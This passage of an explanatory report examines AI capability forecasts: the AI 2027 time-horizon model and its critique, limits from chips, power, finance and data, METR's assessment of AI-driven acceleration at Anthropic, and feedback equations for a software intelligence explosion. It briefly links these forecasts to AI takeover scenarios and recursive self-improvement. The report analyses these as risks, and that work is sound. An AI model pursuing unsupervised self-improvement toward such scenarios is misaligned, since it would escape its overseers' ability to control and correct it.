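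T(n) = τ(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The model's central values were τ = 4.5 and d = 0.9, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. A horizon of 2,000 hours is 13 doublings away. These would take 58 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but only about 34 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All later doublings fit into the next 11 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. These figures don't include any speed-up the model adds for AI doing research.

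In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal argued that there was little evidence for this curve, and that many others fitted the same few data points but gave very different dates. Oddly, the formula's date for an infinite horizon, τ/(1 − d), does not depend on the present horizon. A system that started at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and then reach infinity a month later.

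*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, acknowledged several errors, and the AI 2027 team paid titotal $500. Correcting one of the errors, a bug in the code, moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median in the version based on time horizons from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, a large change that still leaves the scenario's date plausible.

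They defended the shape of the curve. They replied to the nanosecond example by arguing that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date, so a lower starting horizon should come with a slower first doubling. With that adjustment, the curve would take about 160 years to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes.

They also conceded that their published reasoning was underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for their curve. They still concluded that 45% was too low, for two reasons that don't depend on the recent data. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), the doublings must get easier at some point. That is a good argument that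 the curve eventually steepens, but it doesn't show where. They accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before such a system arrives, but think this is less likely.

The second reason is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which carry over between projects. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can handle several weeks of work is not necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years.

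The value of d is largely a matter of intuition. Eli Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be, then worked out what his answers implied for d. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. The authors chose 0.92 for the next model, and they had also lengthened the current doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. In the simple formula, these two changes delay an infinite horizon from 45 months away to between 69 and 75 months away.

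Fithian found that progress got harder once tasks exceeded about half an hour, which is evidence against the view that doublings in task length get easier. But Lifland expects them to become substantially easier only for projects of weeks to months, and METR's tasks have just begun to reach that range.

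## Whether chips, power, money and data can keep growing

Forecasters study the inputs behind the capability trend to judge when it might slow. The largest is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000, which would require enough chips, power, money and training data.

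### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as if it were extra chips, so its growth is the product of three factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together these give a factor of 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms add another factor of 3.5, so a model trained a year later needs 3.5 times less compute for the same result. This is the least certain of the three estimates, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

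Multiplied together, the central figures give growth of about 18 times a year. If spending on training stopped growing, the other two factors would still give about 5 times a year. The second figure is optimistic because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute.

Outsiders know little about the size of recent training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February that no company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they stressed their uncertainty. Time horizons grew several-fold over that year. If the guess is right, the gains came from reinforcement learning, better algorithms and the many smaller runs behind each model. A company's total compute would then matter more than the size of its largest run.

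### The limits as they looked in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2×10²⁵ operations.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, using many US sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
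| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency, the delay while signals pass through a model's layers one after another, limits how much training fits into a given number of months. The study concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. In its projections, power runs short first, then chips. It did not determine whether companies would want to pay the hundreds of billions of dollars involved.

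That conclusion allows for a slowdown. If Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations, as Ryan Greenblatt guessed, compute has to grow only about threefold a year to reach 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2030. But analysts have predicted the end of rapid scaling too early before. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an older report that AI developers would have to stop relying on ever more compute, but they have continued to do so.

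### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Spending growth of 70% a year, combined with a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, would produce the later rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

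The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about 4 times a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five, and from then on their compute can grow little faster than the world's.

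To quadruple the world's compute every year with chips improving 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, that means $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of today's US economy. Epoch concludes that this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending adds new chips every year.

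Companies have also increased training compute by letting each run last longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Training runs for leading models should reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless companies added chips faster.

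Larger expansions take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimated that it takes about half a year to get tens of thousands of chips, two years to complete a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five years to build a new factory. It also estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money would therefore have to wait longer at each step. Its best guess was that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of 2030 as the trend at the time suggested.

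The leading companies have not slowed down yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Demand from users was also growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model, so high demand can slow research even while it brings in money for more chips.

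### Electricity and grid connections

The power needed to train a leading model has more than doubled each year. A white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI projected that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The same paper put all US AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025 used 300 megawatts. The growth trend it reported implied that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

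Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the record holder was Colossus 2 in Memphis, equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest site that Epoch lists for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. A doubling every seven months would give 5 to 6 million by then, so known plans fall below the trend. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, but Colossus 1 took 122 days, so companies still have some time to add to those plans.

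A data centre also needs a grid connection or its own power plant. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its site in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the data centre would not pay its fair share of the grid's costs. The 2024 study estimated that companies could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, and that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplied. If those estimates are right, the need for electricity can delay a large expansion by years but is unlikely to stop one that investors are willing to fund.

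### Training data

Data needs grow more slowly than compute. Under the usual rule for efficient training, a model with 100 times the training compute should get about 10 times the data, so if compute grows fivefold each year, data should grow about 2.2-fold. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2027–2029, about when growth in training compute slows sharply.

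Reasoning models have made the limited supply of text less important. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts, so developers need tasks whose results can be checked more than they need text. Management and research strategy offer few such tasks, so a shortage of data is more likely to hold back this kind of work, where models are already weakest.

### Money and the 2026 sell-off

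*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which do much of the spending, invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to invest $720–740 billion in the full year and more in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left over after such investments, was $62 billion over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at every company but Microsoft, so further growth at this pace depends on borrowing.

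In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that money was unlikely to be the next limit. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Separate companies borrow the money, buy the equipment and lease it out, then repay the lenders from the rent. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the chip debt it doesn't support, which is also repaid after the rest.

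A fall in AI shares in the autumn tested this conclusion. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, and the shares peaked on 6 October. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. The Nasdaq was by then more than 10% below its peak. Later that month it lost 10% in its worst week since 2020, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Some causes, including the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive, had little to do with the returns on AI.

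Smaller builders suffered most. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, had lost at least half their value since the October record. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a new high. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Nvidia, which had invested in its customers and backed their loans, became more selective about doing so.

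Evidence of a cut in spending is much weaker. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plans by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries from suppliers. Google had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing in history during the worst week of the sell-off, which suggests investors were still willing to fund AI. But all the spending plans above predate November, so the companies' next forecasts will be better evidence than share prices. Even a sharp cut would take time to affect AI capabilities, because sites now under construction will keep opening for a year or two.

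If spending stopped growing, the computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 2.5. A collapse in lending would be worse. Croucher compares the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with capacity. AI chips left over from a bust would not last as long as those networks, since Google expects its servers to last six years.

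### What slower compute would do to capability

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to estimate the effect on time horizons. It has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. The second equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve, which depends on E, the compute used for experiments. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training compute and experimental compute both take twice as long to double, so do algorithmic quality and the time horizon.

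This last step assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. One common slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the models were trained. They estimate that ten times the compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

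They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the same horizon comes seven years later than the trend predicts, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% success comes seven years late instead of two.

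Models reached a horizon of about a working week in November 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, models would have reached this in January 2028 even without a slowdown, so the study's dates are too late. Its reasoning about delays still applies to future milestones. The table uses the projection that starts from Claude Opus 4.6 and doubles the doubling time from January 2028, as would happen in this model if compute growth halved.

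| Horizon at 50% success | Doubling time before 2028 | No slowdown | Slowdown from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 131 days | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Working month | 196 days | March 2028 | May 2028 |
| Working year | 131 days | October 2028 | July 2029 |
| Working year | 196 days | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

Halving the growth rate doubles the time left to reach a milestone when the slowdown starts. A milestone that was nine months away would take eighteen months, and one that was two years away would take four years. Both would still be reached, because a horizon that keeps doubling eventually passes any fixed length. A sceptic would need a reason for growth to stop altogether to rule a milestone out, and none of the limits on chips, power or money provides one before 2030.

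The AI Futures Project also estimates a modest delay. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, new data had raised the measured pace to about 75% of that in *AI 2027*.

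These delays assume that AI does not take over much of the research. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input that limits research. This excludes a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive accelerating progress, and they say their model holds only until one begins. If automated researchers can find better algorithms without many more chips, a slowdown in 2028 would matter little to a company that had such researchers in 2027. A company without them by then could face many years of slower progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* described substantial automation of AI research in 2025 as likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have.

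## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, and AI companies use them heavily in their own research. If that use is already speeding up AI progress, a slowdown in the growth of computing power around 2028 may come too late to have much effect on it.

Two measures of the effect are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the research work that staff get done. The pace of progress is the rate at which overall capability rises, stated as a multiple of an earlier rate. The uplift is usually the larger number, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a rough formula for the connection in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

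speed of software progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the work that researchers get done and their compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

### Why self-reported uplift misleads

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers worked on some coding issues with AI and on others without it. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average, according to a later note by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. The result doesn't show how current tools affect developers, because the trial used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and part of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI. But it does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them.

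METR could not run the same kind of trial later because developers' preference for working with AI had become too strong. That preference suggests the tools had started to help, but it also removed the best way to measure how much. Engineers and researchers who answered a METR survey estimated their own uplift from AI at around 2x.

People can also report a real speed-up that adds little to research. Staff at METR use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. If AI lets someone write that code 20 times faster, but the code is worth only a twentieth as much as ordinary code, an hour spent on it produces no more value than an hour of ordinary work without AI.

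Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains. In March 2026 their median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by 4. Greenblatt pointed out that nobody had defined this figure precisely. On one natural reading, it means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. He thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that informal estimates from staff had reached about 12 times by the autumn.

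### What eight times as much code implies

Counting finished work avoids some of the problems with asking people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code into the company's codebase per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole. His simplest model is U = M^β, where U is the labour uplift, M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He set β to one half, roughly the median answer when he asked people. With M = 8, this gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83. The model assumes that AI does not help with the other half of the job.

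Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two kinds of work depend on each other and high when one can replace the other. The answer might seem to depend on this number, because extra code should be nearly worthless if it can't make up for less of everything else.

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
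| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the eightfold rise in code limits which speed-ups are possible in each case. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have cut their coding time, freeing many hours for other work, so AI must have made each remaining hour of coding extremely productive to reach eight times the output. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have spent more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough.

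The quality of the code is a more serious problem. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per issue. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it then more than tripled in two quarters.

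Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up software progress by about 1.65 times if compute stayed the same. The estimate covers only coding, so help with other parts of research would raise it. It also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

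### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has since measured the pace of progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models to test them itself, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

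Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, but in the spring it was unclear whether this was a single large step that would be followed by a return to the old rate. METR saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models, which helped to answer that question. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone are still consistent with a single step, but that those of the internal models rule it out. Recent additions raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

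| Estimate of the pace since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

The earlier period for METR's overall judgment runs from March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The lowest estimate Anthropic published in April, which used a break at about the same date, was close to this at 1.86 times.

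The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysing the scores. Other methods produce a range that extends almost to no speed-up, so the choice of method matters more than the noise in the data. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its own record could be the better guide.

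Most of the METR staff involved agreed that "about twice" was likely, and METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. The gap between test scores and everyday performance suggests that progress on messier work may have sped up less. The earlier rate could also have been unusually slow. In addition, Anthropic's models now score so highly on many benchmarks that the tests no longer measure them well.

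### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen and state its main conclusions, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence.

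The redactions weaken conclusions about the causes of the speed-up more than conclusions about its size. The public index alone supports a pace of about twice the old one fairly well, since its central figure is 1.9. For the causes, readers depend almost entirely on METR's judgment. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it was not decisive even for people who saw it.

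METR disclosed some pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It had begun checking how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled that check before METR reached a conclusion. The assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, when faster progress might have appealed to investors. But the company had promised to treat a doubled pace of progress as a warning sign, which gave it a reason to prefer a lower estimate.

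### The August risk report

That promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company responds to dangerous capabilities. Cotra summarises the policy's test for "dramatic acceleration" as two conditions. Overall capability must be rising, or about to rise, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research. The cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

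In April, Anthropic said the speed-up in its research from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 was plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The data were too noisy to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement that the factor was below 2 conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had.

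*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

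### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It acknowledged that other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but in its view AI became the main reason that progress stayed fast.

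METR understands that the AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this could change soon. Any speed-up so far therefore comes mostly from AI helping researchers, who still make the central decisions.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The best models across the industry started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that this speedup was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had no similar speedup until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have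 got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

This would help explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier period. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because reinforcement learning can grow quickly from a small share of the training budget without making the whole budget grow faster. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it could have checked this, but the public can't. Future results should help separate the two explanations. If AI is causing the speed-up, progress should keep accelerating as the models get better at research, and OpenAI should see a second break of its own.

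### Who gets the credit for extra compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is used to train the final models, but not in research compute, which is used to run experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy or set aside more chips to test them.

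His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. In this formula, the benefit of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to research compute. A company that had the right number of chips before would therefore multiply its research compute by K as well, as long as chips cost the same. Software progress would then speed up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

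so labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute for the other 45%. If K is 2, labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37, which together make 2. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the total acceleration and research compute 36%, with 20% left for other causes. On those figures, AI without the additional chips would have raised the pace to only about 1.4 times the old rate.

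The weakest assumption is that Anthropic can get more research compute at a constant cost. Chips are scarce, and a company that moves them into research has fewer for training models or serving customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, Tadepalli replies that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute before AI could be credited with the full 80%. Anthropic could also have been slow to move its chips. But AI would get 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli considers implausible because AI companies watch their use of compute so closely. The result also depends on the exponents, and labour would need about 90% of the weight to produce METR's figure. Comments from some of the people METR interviewed support his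 account. One said that researchers were no longer limited by code, only by ideas and compute.

Tadepalli inferred the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and this data could replace Tadepalli's assumption.

Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the additional research compute if AI had never improved, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli's split between AI and added compute is more useful for predicting what happens next. If more than a third of the acceleration comes from adding chips to research, the acceleration will be harder to sustain once a company can no longer add them so quickly.

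The two estimates of labour uplift also differ. Cotra reasons that a doubled pace would require an uplift of perhaps 10 times, four times Kwa's central figure. Part of the gap may be because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only coding. But if uplift is still close to Kwa's estimate, compute or other causes must explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Google DeepMind's different result

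Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

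This is a useful check on Anthropic's figures because it shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without visibly changing its pace of progress. AI may still have contributed, since improvements get harder to find as a field advances and AI assistance might be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. DeepMind also uses its own index, so a different choice of benchmarks could account for part of the contrast with Anthropic.

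Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, gave AI more credit a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which can happen while people still direct most of the work. His remark might reflect a change since October, or a real contribution that was too small to change the index's trend. He was also promoting his company's models, and an executive's impression is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

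## How automated AI research could accelerate itself

So far, AI has sped up progress mainly by helping human researchers. If AI did the research itself, every improvement in AI would increase the supply of researchers. Progress would then speed up on its own, unless the difficulty of finding new improvements grew faster than that supply.

### The feedback equation

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well:

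growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, L is research labour and θ is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, a company whose software has doubled needs 1.6 times as many researchers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. So far, companies have met that need by hiring people and buying chips.

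Suppose that AI supplies the labour and that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates when λ exceeds β. The table sets λ to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
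| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times | the same | 1.23 times |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 21 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 28 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 31 months | 10 years | 136 years |

With β = 0.7, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 32 months, at which point A becomes infinite. No real system could follow it that far, because the twentieth doubling would take three and a half days, which is too short to train a large model. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Software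 progress must also have a ceiling, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert. Near that ceiling, β would rise and the doublings would slow down.

The infinity therefore means only that the equation stops applying at some point. A takeover forecast depends on how much AI improves before then. Even with β = 1.3, where growth slows from the start, software improves 32-fold in less than four years.

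### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In the simple loop, growth accelerates if r is above 1. The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

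Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to AI software research could be high enough for a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden later modelled its speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The table gives their estimates and others, as collected in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Source | Kind of software | Central r | Range |
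|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

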